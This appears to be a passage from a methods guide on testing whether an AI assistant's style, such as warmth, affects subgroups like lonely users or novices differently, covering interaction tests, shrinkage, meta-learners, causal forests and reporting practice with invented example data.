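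Once people have joined, the researchers should randomise separately within each group. Koti's *Model-Free Tests for Hypotheses of No Quantitative and No Qualitative Interactions* describes this method, called stratified randomisation, as part of a standard design for testing whether a medical marker predicts who benefits. Ordinary coin tosses could easily put 13 of 20 lonely users on one assistant and 7 on the other, though they would rarely produce a serious imbalance among 320.

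### Analysing the invented trial

Suppose the trial recruits 1,600 people, 320 of them lonely, and the estimates happen to equal the true effects.

| Invented data, N = 1,600 | Effect of warmth | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +1 | 1.0 | −1.0 to +3.0 |
| Lonely users | −7 | 2.2 | −11.4 to −2.6 |
| Other users | +3 | 1.1 | +0.8 to +5.2 |
| Others minus lonely users | 10 | 2.5 | 5.1 to 14.9 |

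The average effect is not significant (p = 0.32), but the difference between the groups is four standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 trials.

#### Testing for a sign reversal

A significant interaction shows that the groups' effects differ, but they may still have the same sign, as +1 and +11 do. The Gail–Simon test checks for effects with opposite signs. Its null hypothesis is that warmth either harms no group or helps no group. Researchers divide each group's effect by its standard error, square the result, and add up the squares separately for positive and negative effects. They reject the null hypothesis if the smaller sum exceeds a critical value.

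The invented trial has one group on each side:

lonely users: (−7)²/5 = 9.8
other users: 3²/1.25 = 7.2

(The denominators are the unrounded squared standard errors.) The smaller ratio, 7.2, exceeds 2.71, the critical value for two groups at the 5% significance level, so the trial supports a sign reversal. The formula in *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, gives a p-value of half the chi-square tail probability beyond 7.2, or about 0.004.

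Because 2.71 is 1.645 squared, the test with two groups requires the effects to be in opposite directions and each to pass a one-sided 5% test. This is stricter than requiring a significant interaction. The sample of 784 people that gave 80% power to detect the difference would give only about 42% power to detect the reversal. A sample of 1,600 would give about 79%.

The two tests can give different results, as they did in IHAST, a trial of whether cooling patients during surgery for a bleeding brain aneurysm improved their recovery. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, report that cooling raised the share of men with a good outcome from 57% to 69%, while among women the share fell from 66% to 64%. The interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon test was not (p > 0.2). Cooling probably did more for men than for women, but the trial gives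 little reason to think it harmed women.

Bayman and colleagues also tried a Bayesian analysis, which updates a starting probability of a reversal with the data. The probability rose from 16% to 64%, but it was effectively zero when they counted only reversals of at least 10 percentage points in both directions. This stricter definition is more useful to a developer, because effects of +3 points in one group and −0.1 in the other would hardly justify giving the two groups different assistants.

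#### When the test finds nothing

The Gail–Simon test often misses real reversals, where an effect has the opposite sign in some groups. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) simulated trials of 200 people with such reversals. In one case, 94% of the trials detected the average effect and 77% detected an interaction, but the Gail–Simon test found the reversal in only 4%. The test did much better when effects were large in both directions.

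*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* says that when an interaction is not significant, the overall result should guide decisions about individuals. This rule protects against false subgroup findings, which are common in medicine. But it is risky for a small vulnerable group, because the trial may have had little chance of detecting harm to them. Researchers should decide beforehand how much harm would matter, say 5 points, and check whether the group's confidence interval excludes harm that large. If it doesn't, the trial hasn't shown that the assistant is safe for that group, regardless of the p-value.

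### Differences that depend on the scale

Suppose a confident style makes novices accept 30% of an assistant's errors instead of 20%, and experts 8% instead of 5%. (These figures are invented.) Whether it affects novices more depends on how researchers measure the effect:

| Invented data | Novices | Experts | Larger among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 10 | 3 | Novices |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.5 | 1.6 | Experts |
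| Ratio of the two odds | 1.71 | 1.65 | Novices, barely |

Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds. A researcher who used it on these data would find almost no interaction and might report that expertise makes no difference. A researcher who fitted a straight-line regression to the same data would report that novices are much more affected.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) discuss this problem in experimental psychology in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. An interaction is removable if changing the scale of the outcome can make it disappear, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about mental processes from such interactions. The invented figures can't establish that novices are more susceptible to confident wording, since experts start from a much lower rate. A sign reversal in these rates would not be removable, because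 it would appear on all three scales.

Percentage points are usually the right scale for a product decision because they convert directly into numbers of people and errors. If each group sees 1,000 errors, the confident style leads novices to accept 100 more of them and experts 30 more. The researchers should choose the scale before they see the data and publish the underlying rates so that readers can calculate the comparison on other scales.

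### Predictions, multiple tests and small groups

Before the trial starts, researchers should register the groups and any cut-offs, the outcome and its scale, and the direction they expect. For the invented trial, they might predict that the effect of warmth on wellbeing after a month will be lower among users who score 6 or more on the loneliness scale. If warmth affects both groups equally, a two-sided test gives a false positive 5% of the time, and only half of those false positives will be in the predicted direction. A one-sided test would need about a fifth fewer people, but it can't detect the opposite result, that warmth helps lonely people most. Some researchers expect that result, so a two-sided test is better here.

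Without such a plan, researchers can easily find a difference by trying enough groups. Testing five characteristics against four outcomes takes 20 tests. If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes it 0.0025 here. The invented difference would easily meet this stricter level. But a trial planned around it would need about 1,490 people instead of 784, so it is better to name one main comparison and label the rest exploratory. Searching through many characteristics at once requires other methods.

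Splitting people into only two groups also makes a chance finding harder to recognise. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trial of the drug clomethiazole that seemed to help patients with one type of stroke (p = 0.008), with a tendency to harm the others (p = 0.36). According to the paper, a further trial may not have been justified without an explanation of why the drug would do both. A steady trend across three or more levels is less likely to be due to chance. In the invented trial, researchers could check whether the effect of warmth gets steadily worse from low to medium to high loneliness.

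#### Shrinking noisy estimates

Small groups produce the most extreme results, because their averages vary most by chance. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards what the other groups suggest, and pulling hardest on the least precise ones. In its simplest form,

shrunken estimate = γ × (group's estimate) + (1 − γ) × (overall estimate), where γ = σ²/(σ² + v).

Here σ² is the variance of the true effects between groups, and v is the squared standard error of this group's estimate. Kawano and colleagues evaluate AI systems with a more general version, in which a regression replaces the overall estimate.

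Suppose the true effects of warmth vary between groups with a standard deviation of 4 points, so σ² is 16, and the overall effect is +1. For a group of 40 people, v is 40 and γ is 0.29, so an estimate of −12 shrinks to −2.7. For the 320 lonely users, v is 5 and γ is 0.76, so their estimate shrinks less, from −7 to −5.1.

Across many groups, shrunken estimates are usually closer to the truth than raw ones. But if the group of 40 really does lose 12 points, shrinkage hides most of the harm. Bayman and colleagues mention a safeguard from earlier work by Dixon and Simon, which is to leave a group out of the shrinkage if it was of special interest from the start. Lonely users would qualify in this trial. For other small groups, researchers can publish both the raw and shrunken estimates.

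#### Repeated measures

Measuring people several times makes a trial more precise, but less than the number of measurements suggests. If each person gives k scores and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of that person's average is

s² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

If a person's four weekly scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the variance of their average is 0.7s², where s² is the variance of a single score. Treating the four scores as if they came from four people would give 0.25s² and a standard error about 40% too small. Ju and Aral's analysis of adverts has this weakness because it treated several adverts by one person as independent. Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging each person's scores first or using a model that allows for the correlation.

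A wellbeing score from before the trial helps more. If it correlates at 0.7 with the final score, adding it to the regression multiplies the remaining variance by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and roughly halves the number of people needed.

For short tasks, such as those testing whether a novice accepts a wrong answer, each person can use both assistants in random order, as the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did. This removes stable differences between people from the estimated effect of the trait. The design doesn't suit a month-long trial of wellbeing, because attachment to the warm assistant could affect how someone feels during a later month with the neutral one.

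### Reporting tests of a model by group

Developers can also test an assistant without participants, by sending it prompts that represent different kinds of user. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term disaggregated evaluation for measuring a system's performance separately for different groups of people. They argue that the choices behind such an evaluation influence its results and that evaluators should document those choices.

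One such choice is whether the grader knows who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without information about the user and once with a profile written by a professional. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5 ("safe"). With one, the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. The gap did not fully close when the prompts included details that real users said they would disclose.

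The exact scores depend on the judge, which the researchers didn't formally validate against human experts. A judge given a profile that mentions debt and illness may also mark replies down too readily. Kawano and colleagues discuss a way to correct such errors. An automated judge grades every reply, and people grade a random sample. Researchers then calculate how much higher or lower the human grades are, on average, than the automated grades in that sample, and adjust the overall automated average by that amount. If the judge flags 15% of all replies as unsafe, and people flag 4 percentage points more than the judge in the sample, the corrected figure is 19%.

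A table of results should give the number of prompts and an interval for every group. In this invented test, a warm and a neutral assistant answer the same prompts, each containing a false belief. An error means the assistant agreed with the false belief.

| Simulated user (invented data) | Prompts | Warm assistant's error rate (95% interval) | Increase over neutral, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
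| No personal details | 400 | 10% (7 to 13) | +2 (−1 to +5) |
| Novice | 400 | 12% (9 to 16) | +2 (−1 to +5) |
| Expert | 400 | 9% (7 to 12) | +1 (−2 to +4) |
| Distressed adult | 200 | 20% (15 to 26) | +10 (+5 to +15) |
| Distressed adolescent | 25 | 28% (14 to 48) | +16 (−2 to +34) |
| All prompts | 1,425 | 12% (10 to 14) | +3 (+1 to +5) |

The error rates have Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula when a group is small or errors are rare. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses them too. It compares each group with everyone outside it and applies a Bonferroni correction.

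Looking only at the overall error rate of 12% would miss the result for distressed adults. Distressed adolescents have the highest error rate in the table, but 25 prompts are too few to tell whether their true rate is higher than that of distressed adults. Even if their true rate were 12%, a group this small would show a rate of 20% or more about one time in six. Because rates in small groups vary more by chance, a report that gives only the worst group's result will often be giving the smallest group's.

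Evaluators often leave out small groups or merge them into "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper proposes a regression that borrows information from related groups, and reports more accurate estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. For distressed adolescents, this method would draw on the results for adolescents and for distressed people, but it would still miss a problem that arises only when someone is both. Extra prompts cost far less than extra participants, so it is better here to write several hundred more for distressed adolescents and rerun the test. The prompts should be new, because repeating the same 25 would mostly measure how consistently the assistant answers them.

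## Finding differences with meta-learners and causal forests

Interaction tests compare groups that researchers named in advance. Suppose the team behind the invented trial recorded 30 characteristics of each user beforehand, including age, loneliness, AI literacy and sleep, but isn't sure which ones matter. If warmth affected everyone equally, testing all 435 pairs of characteristics for interactions at the 5% level would produce about 22 false findings.

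Meta-learners and causal forests use machine learning to search all the characteristics together and estimate τ(x), the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for users with profile x. They are worth using when there are many baseline characteristics, no obvious grouping and, usually, thousands of participants. A team that already suspects loneliness matters is better off testing it directly, because 784 people are enough to detect the invented difference. A search needs more people because it uses part of the data to find a pattern and the rest to check that the pattern is real.

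### Five meta-learners

An ordinary prediction model learns from examples with known answers, but nobody knows the effect of warmth on any single user. A meta-learner therefore breaks the problem into predictions a model can learn, such as a lonely user's wellbeing score with the neutral assistant. Any kind of prediction model can be used, from a simple regression to a neural network.

In the formulas below, W is 1 for the warm assistant and 0 for the neutral one. Users with profile x have a mean score of μ₁(x) with the warm assistant and μ₀(x) with the neutral one. Each of these users gets the warm assistant with probability e(x), which is 0.5 for everyone in the invented trial. A hat marks an estimate.

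#### The S-learner

The S-learner trains a single model on everybody, with the assistant as one more input:

τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0).

To estimate a warm assistant's effect on a lonely 70-year-old, researchers run the model once with the assistant set to warm and once with it set to neutral, then subtract the second result from the first. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) found in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* that this works well when a treatment has no effect on most people.

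Its typical failure is to miss real effects. In the invented trial, lonely users score 10 to 20 points below the others, while warmth changes scores by only 3 or 7 points. A model that keeps only the strongest predictors may drop the assistant variable, which makes the estimated effect zero for everyone.

#### The T-learner

The T-learner trains two models, one on each assistant's users:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

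The T-learner, which fits a separate model for each assistant, works best when scores follow very different patterns with the two assistants. Neither model is fitted to estimate the difference, so subtracting their predictions can create differences that don't exist. Künzel and colleagues give an example with ten treated people, many untreated people, and the same effect for everybody. The large group has enough data to reveal a line with two jumps in it, but ten points justify only a straight line, so the estimated effect has two jumps as well.

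Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe a related problem. Many models shrink their coefficients towards zero to avoid fitting noise, and they often shrink them more when they have less data. Suppose, in another invented case, that loneliness lowers wellbeing by 10 points with either assistant and warmth has no effect. A model trained on 9,500 users of the neutral assistant might estimate the effect of loneliness as −9 points, and one trained on 500 users of the warm assistant might estimate it as −5. The T-learner would then estimate that warmth helps lonely users 4 points more than it helps others.

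#### The X-learner

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for such unequal groups. It begins with the same two models as the T-learner, then uses each to fill in the score that the other assistant's users never had:

D = Y − μ̂₀(x) for warm users, and D = μ̂₁(x) − Y for neutral users.

If a lonely user with the warm assistant scores 40, and the model predicts 55 for such a user with the neutral one, her imputed effect is −15. The researchers then fit one model of D among warm users, τ̂₁(x), and another among neutral users, τ̂₀(x), and combine them:

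τ̂(x) = g(x)τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x))τ̂₁(x).

The weight g(x) is usually the estimated probability of getting the warm assistant. If a company tries a warm style on 5% of its users, τ̂₁(x) gets 95% of the weight. That estimate relies on the neutral model, which was trained on plenty of data.

Mistakes in the initial predictions carry over into the imputed effects. If the neutral model predicts 60 for lonely users instead of 55, the imputed effect for every lonely user in the warm group is 5 points too low. In simulations where the treatment had no effect, the X-learner also usually did worse than the S-learner, though much better than the T-learner.

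#### The R-learner

Nie and Wager's R-learner removes whatever users' profiles already predict before it looks for effects. Let m(x) be the mean score of users with profile x, ignoring which assistant they got. Then

Y − m(x) = (W − e(x))τ(x) + noise.

The left side shows how far a user's score was from what their profile predicted, and W − e(x) does the same for the assistant. The method first estimates m and e, then chooses the function τ that minimises the average of

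[(Y − m̂(x)) − (W − ê(x))τ(x)]².

For the lonely user who scored 40, m(x) is 51.5, halfway between 48 and 55. Her residual is 40 − 51.5 = −11.5, and dividing it by W − e(x) = 0.5 gives −23. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) describes the R-learner as a regression of these ratios on users' profiles, weighted by (W − e(x))².

The estimates of m and e for each user have to come from models trained without that user, which is called cross-fitting. Otherwise a flexible model could memorise the score of 40, and the residual would be zero, with nothing left to learn from.

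The method's strength is that m̂ and ê can be fairly rough. For one family of models, Nie and Wager prove that the estimated effects have the same error bounds as if the true m and e were known, provided the errors in m̂ and ê shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people. This requirement is lenient, since at a rate of n^(−1/4) a sample 16 times larger only halves the error.

The R-learner gets little information from users with a given profile if nearly all of them got the same assistant. Their average weight is e(x)(1 − e(x)), where e(x) is the probability that a user with profile x got the warm assistant. This weight is 0.25 if a fair coin toss decided the assistant, but only about 0.05 if 5% of these users got the warm one. When the weight is that low, the estimates for these users depend mostly on data from other users.

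#### The DR-learner

DR stands for doubly robust. The DR-learner gives each user a score,

ψ = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + [(W − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x)))] × (Y − μ̂_W(x)),

and then fits a model that predicts ψ from users' profiles. The score starts from the predicted effect and corrects it by how far the user's outcome was from the prediction for the assistant they actually got, μ̂_W(x). Take the same lonely user with the warm assistant. The models predict 48 with warmth and 55 without, her chance of getting the warm assistant was 0.5, and she scored 40:

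ψ = (48 − 55) + (40 − 48)/0.5 = −7 − 16 = −23.

This doesn't mean that warmth cost her 23 points. She scored 8 points below the prediction for someone like her, perhaps because she had a bad month, and the formula doubled the shortfall. Here are four invented lonely users:

| Assistant | Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 40 | −7 + (40 − 48)/0.5 | −23 |
| Warm | 56 | −7 + (56 − 48)/0.5 | +9 |
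| Neutral | 50 | −7 − (50 − 55)/0.5 | +3 |
| Neutral | 60 | −7 − (60 − 55)/0.5 | −17 |

None of the four scores is close to −7, but their average is exactly −7. In a real sample, the average usually won't match the true effect exactly. Individual wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 20, so ψ has a standard deviation of 40. Even if warmth lowered every lonely user's wellbeing by exactly 7 points, their ψ scores would mostly fall between −85 and +71. The average over 320 lonely users has a standard error of 40/√320, or 2.2 points, the same as in the planned comparison between groups.

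The correction also protects against bad predictions. If the models wrongly predicted 60 for every lonely user with either assistant, the four scores would be −40, −8, +20 and 0, which still average −7. Sechidis and colleagues explain that the average is reliable in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the assignment probabilities are right. In a randomised trial, researchers know the assignment probabilities.

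Kennedy's *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects* (2020) gives the formal theory and uses separate parts of the sample for the different steps. Roughly, the errors in the outcome predictions and in the probabilities multiply, so when both are small, the resulting error is much smaller.

Failures typically come from extreme probabilities. If only 5% of users like her got the warm assistant, her score would be −7 − 8/0.05 = −167, and a few such users could dominate the results.

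#### Choosing between them

The R- and DR-learners are nearly the same method when an even coin toss decides which assistant each person gets. The R-learner then weights everyone equally, and both methods gave −23 for the lonely user. They differ more when assignment is uneven, as it is when people choose their own assistant.

Künzel and colleagues compared the S-, T- and X-learners in many simulations. Each did best in some of them, and the X-learner was never the worst. Their rule of thumb is to use the X-learner unless the effect is probably zero for most people. They did not test the R- or DR-learner, so their results don't show that the X-learner beats either one. For an evenly randomised trial of warmth, the R- or DR-learner is a sensible default because it can use the known probability of assignment.

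The choice of meta-learner matters less in very large samples. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 38,218 registered voters, out of about 229,000, received a letter promising to tell their neighbours whether they had voted. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. The X-learner's estimates were highest among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, and significantly negative for a small number who had voted only once. The S- and T-learners gave similar estimates, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. In smaller samples simulated from the same data, the T-learner did worst and the X-learner best.

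Researchers can also test a method by adding a known effect to their own data. Nie and Wager did this with a study of nearly 1.9 million voters, in which phone calls had no detectable effect on turnout. They changed some of the recorded outcomes to create an effect that depended on age and voting history, so they knew what a good method should find. The team in the invented trial could randomly split the 800 neutral users in half, subtract 7 points from the scores of the lonely users in one half, and check whether their method detects the difference. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to find a real effect of that size in a trial this small.

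### How a causal forest works

A causal forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each of which uses yes-or-no questions to divide users into groups. Wager and Athey developed the method in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. Nie and Wager note that Athey, Tibshirani and Wager later built a version that uses residuals, which makes it more robust when assignment isn't random.

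The procedure starts with the residuals that the R-learner uses. Vanacore, Groot and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring*, estimate m(x) and e(x) with two ordinary forests, then subtract. In the invented trial, the average residuals would be:

| Invented data | Warm assistant | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 48 − 51.5 = −3.5 | 55 − 51.5 = +3.5 |
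| Other users | 68 − 66.5 = +1.5 | 65 − 66.5 = −1.5 |

The large gap in wellbeing between lonely users and everyone else is gone, but the effects of warmth remain as the differences of −7 and +3 across the rows.

Next, the software grows the trees. An ordinary tree splits users where their outcomes differ, but a causal tree splits them where the *effect* differs. A simplified version of the rule rates each possible split by

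(share on one side) × (share on the other side) × (difference in effects)².

The split by loneliness gets a score of 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16. Suppose warmth helps the younger half of users by 2 points and doesn't help the older half. The split by age then gets a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. A split by income gets a score of 0 if warmth has the same effect on rich and poor users, even if income predicts wellbeing better than loneliness or age does. The tree therefore splits on loneliness first, then searches for further splits within each branch.

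The software picks the largest differences it can find, so those differences are partly luck. In a trial of 1,600 people, the difference in effects between two equal halves has a standard error of 2 points. If the software compares 20 unrelated splits and none of the differences is real, the largest will typically be about 4 points. *Honest estimation* uses some people to choose a tree's splits and others to estimate the effects within its groups, so a split chosen by luck will show no difference, on average, among the second set of people.

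Honest estimation leaves each tree with little data. If a tree draws half of the 1,600 people and uses half of those for its estimates, the estimates rest on 400 people, of whom about 80 are lonely, or 40 for each assistant. A forest therefore combines hundreds or thousands of trees, each grown on a different random sample.

To estimate the effect for a profile x, the forest gives most weight to people who often end up in the same group as x. If a user shares a group of ten with x in one tree and isn't in x's group in the other, her weight over the two trees is (1/10 + 0)/2, or 0.05. With αᵢ(x) as the weight of user i, the estimate is essentially

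τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e)(Yᵢ − m) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − e)².

If all the weight falls on lonely users, the residuals in the table give −1.75/0.25 = −7.

The forest also provides a standard error for each estimate, based on how much the estimate varies between batches of trees grown on different parts of the sample. A confidence interval built from this standard error applies to only one profile at a time, so someone who searches 1,000 intervals for users harmed by warmth will find some by chance.

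### Checking the estimates

A causal forest estimates a different effect for nearly every user even when warmth affects everyone equally, so researchers have to check that the variation is real. All the checks below require predictions for each user from a model trained without that user's data. For a forest, these can be out-of-bag predictions, which use only the trees grown without that user.

#### Calibration regression

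This test asks whether people with higher predicted effects really have higher ones. Let τ̄ be the average predicted effect. The researchers fit

Y − m̂(x) = α × τ̄(W − e) + β × (τ̂(x) − τ̄)(W − e) + error.

A β of 1 means the predicted differences are the right size on average, and a β of 0 means they are useless. Suppose a forest predicts −15 for lonely users and +5 for everyone else, when the true effects are −7 and +3. Both sets average +1 across all users. The forest identifies the right group, but it predicts a gap of 20 points when the true gap is 10, so β is 0.5.

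#### Best linear projection

Researchers can regress users' doubly robust scores on their characteristics to see which characteristics go with larger effects. In the invented trial, a regression on loneliness gives an intercept of +3 and a coefficient of −10, with a standard error of about 2.5, which matches the interaction test. When the regression includes several characteristics, each coefficient describes the difference in effect associated with one of them while the others stay fixed.

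Regressing the forest's predicted effects instead would treat predictions as if they were data. For the forest that predicted −15 for lonely users and +5 for the others, the coefficient on loneliness would be −20 with a standard error of zero, because all users in the same group have the same prediction.

Vanacore and colleagues studied 5,163 sessions of online maths tutoring and estimated that a session raised the chance of answering the next problem correctly by 4.0 percentage points on average. They then regressed the predicted effects and reported that they were larger for longer sessions and for students who had been tutored more often before. But the causal forest's inputs described only the student's earlier work and predicted performance, so two students with the same inputs would have the same predicted effect whether their session lasted two minutes or twenty. The finding about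 session length therefore reflects what kinds of students had long sessions, and isn't evidence that long sessions work better.

#### Sorted group effects

Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed a check that is easier to explain to non-statisticians. Researchers train a model on part of the sample, use it to sort the remaining people into fifths by predicted effect, and average the doubly robust scores in each fifth.

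Suppose 60% of the people in the fifth with the lowest predictions are lonely. The true average effect there is 0.6 × (−7) + 0.4 × 3 = −3. In the other four fifths, 10% are lonely and the average effect is +2. With 800 people held out, the lowest fifth has 160 people and a 95% interval of about −9 to +3, so the apparent harm could easily be due to chance. With 8,000 held out, the interval would be about −5 to −1. The result also depends on how the sample is split, so repeating the procedure over many random splits and reporting the median is better than showing one split with a favorable result.

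#### Rank-weighted average treatment effects

Yadlowsky and colleagues' rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, avoids having to choose fifths or tenths. Researchers rank held-out people by predicted effect, for example from most harmed to least. For every share q of the ranking, they calculate the average effect among the people ranked in that share, minus the overall average. One version of RATE is the area under the resulting curve:

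RATE = ∫₀¹ [effect among the first q − overall effect] dq.

In the invented trial, a perfect ranking would put all the lonely users first. The curve would be −7 − 1 = −8 for the first fifth of users, −2 for the first half, and 0 for everyone. The area would be about −3.2, compared with about 0 for a random ranking. The test is useful when a team wants to know whom to protect first, because a model can rank people well even if its predictions are too large or too small.

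Sechidis and colleagues suggest a workflow for drug trials that starts with an overall test for differences. Analysts continue searching even if the test finds none, because it may lack the power to detect a real difference. Specialists then compare the results with outside evidence.

### Misleading rankings

Forest software usually ranks variables by importance, often measured by how frequently the trees split on them. Some variable always ranks first, even if warmth affects everyone equally. A variable with many values, like age, can rank above a yes-or-no one just because it offers more places to split. If a trial records several related measures, such as two loneliness scales, a depression score and the number of close friends, the trees may divide their splits among them, and none will look important. The ranking also doesn't give the direction of a difference, so loneliness could rank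 first because warmth helps lonely people or because it harms them.

Rankings of people are even more misleading if researchers check them on the data that produced them. In the most extreme case, researchers would sort users by each user's own doubly robust score. If those scores had a standard deviation of 40, the top fifth would average about +56 and the bottom fifth about −56, even if warmth had no effect on anybody. Checking a flexible model on its own training data causes a milder version of the same error.

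The range of the estimates isn't evidence either. Vanacore and colleagues describe substantial variation between tutoring sessions, with estimated effects from −20.6 to +20.0 percentage points. But the standard deviation of the estimates was only 3.5 points, so those extremes are very unusual among the 5,163 sessions and don't establish that tutoring badly harmed any particular kind of student.

### Causal forests in two randomised studies

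#### Stories about a possible future

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. They ran one experiment about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and another about a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). They randomly assigned participants to write such a story, read an expert's text on the same issue, or write with the same AI about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing about the issue made it feel closer to participants' own lives. In the two experiments, the effect was 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading, and 0.80 and 0.90 compared with unrelated writing.

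The researchers had registered exploratory causal forests in advance. They fitted eight, one for each combination of experiment, comparison and outcome, then projected the doubly robust scores onto 13 or 17 characteristics. Only prior familiarity with the issue remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When the comparison was unrelated writing, the effect on closeness was smaller by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second for each standard deviation of familiarity. When the comparison was reading, the differences were 0.09 and 0.07 and not significant.

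The forests produced 120 coefficients in total. About six would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and nine did. The results for personal distress, a questionnaire measure of how easily someone becomes upset in tense situations, show why correction matters:

| Change in the effect on closeness per standard deviation of distress | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with unrelated writing | −0.18 (p = .018) | +0.07 (p = .396) |
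| Compared with reading | −0.09 (p = .213) | +0.18 (p = .012) |

A team that ran only the first experiment and didn't correct its p-values could have reported that the stories affect easily distressed people less, while running only the second could have led it to report the opposite.

Age is more promising, although it wasn't significant after correction either. The effect on closeness, compared with unrelated writing, was 0.21 standard deviations smaller for older people in both experiments (p = .010 and .015). The correction was applied within each forest separately, so it doesn't account for this agreement between experiments. Age would be a good characteristic to name in advance in a third experiment.

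Each forest used only 564 to 644 people, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. The comparisons with unrelated writing also included four characteristics that arose during the task, such as the length of the story and the share of AI suggestions that people accepted. The assigned task can affect these characteristics, which creates the same problem as grouping users by their trust at the end of a trial. The familiarity result probably holds, because a simpler comparison without them agreed with it. In the first experiment, the effect on closeness was 1.09 standard deviations among people with low familiarity and 0.52 among the rest.

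#### Hints for a million students

Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, analysed a free tutoring site where students who answered a science question wrongly got a randomly chosen form of help, or none, before trying again. People wrote all the hints and explanations. For each of about 7,500 hints and explanations, the researchers fitted a causal forest comparing students who saw it with students who got no help, then applied a calibration test and a RATE test. They also ran simple interaction tests on one student characteristic at a time. The table shows how often each method found that the help affected students differently, using a correction that allows about a fifth of the findings to be false.

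| Hints with a detected difference, by outcome | Second attempt correct | Ability at end of session | Session completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| RATE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Interaction with current ability | 0.9% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

For final ability, the simple interaction revealed far more than the forests did. Some of that 8% may come from the site's scoring, because a student's current level affects how much later answers can change the final estimate. Still, the result fits the advice to test a likely moderator directly.

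The researchers also asked whether choosing help for each student would beat giving everyone the option that was best on average. Personalising was significantly better for only three hints when the outcome was the second attempt, and for one when it was final ability. They conclude that students may often differ too little for personalising to improve much on a well-chosen common option.

Each forest used only a small fraction of the million students. In the paper's example question, between 872 and 986 students got each option. A trial with 1,800 students and a 50% success rate has 80% power to detect a difference in a hint's effect between two equal halves of the students only if that difference is at least about 13 percentage points. That is about twice the average effect of help in biology, which was 6.1 points, so many useful differences could have gone undetected. The questions also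 mostly tested recall, and the effects of help may vary more when students have to reason.

Neither study varied an assistant's tone, so neither directly tests whether warmth affects lonely people or novices differently. They do show that a causal forest may find little with a few hundred or even a couple of thousand people. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues recorded loneliness scores before it began, but its 2,028 participants would be at the low end of the sample size needed to search for such differences.

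### A reporting checklist

A paper that uses a meta-learner or causal forest to claim that a trait affects users differently should report the following:

1. *The characteristics, fixed in advance.* The plan should list every input and confirm that researchers measured it before users met the assistant. It should also name the outcome, the learner and the checks. If the authors tried several learners, they should report the results of all of them.

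2. *Clustering by user.* If each person contributes several conversations, all of them should go into the same part of every data split. Otherwise a model can learn about a user from Monday's chat and appear to predict Tuesday's. Vanacore and colleagues handled this well by keeping each student's work together.

3. *Overlap.* Readers need to know the range of assignment probabilities. In an even trial they are all 0.5, but in Vanacore and colleagues' data they ran from 0.03 to 0.89, mostly between 0.05 and 0.20. Where a probability is close to 0 or 1, the data contain almost no comparison, and the estimate depends on what the model assumes.

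4. *Validation on held-out people.* The calibration slope, the sorted group effects and any RATE should come with intervals, including when they show nothing. A chart of variable importance is no substitute. It also helps to rerun the analysis with different random seeds and more trees, since a result that changes each time isn't stable enough to act on.

5. *Replication in a new sample.* The authors should turn the finding into a fixed rule, such as a score of 6 or more on the loneliness scale, and test it on new people with an ordinary interaction test. The new trial should be large enough to detect a smaller difference than the first one found, because the search will have favoured patterns that chance exaggerated.

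## Choosing an assistant's behaviour when groups respond differently

Suppose a second trial confirms the invented result that warmth lowers lonely users' wellbeing by 7 points and raises everyone else's by 3. The developer still has to decide who gets which assistant. It could release the style with the best average effect, release the style that suits the worst-affected group, let users choose, or have software choose for them.

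### Four policies and their errors

The simplest policy is to give everyone the style with the best average effect. The warm style scores 1.0 points higher on average than the neutral one, so the developer would release it. The developer needs only an ordinary trial and no information about individual users, but all of the harm falls on lonely users.

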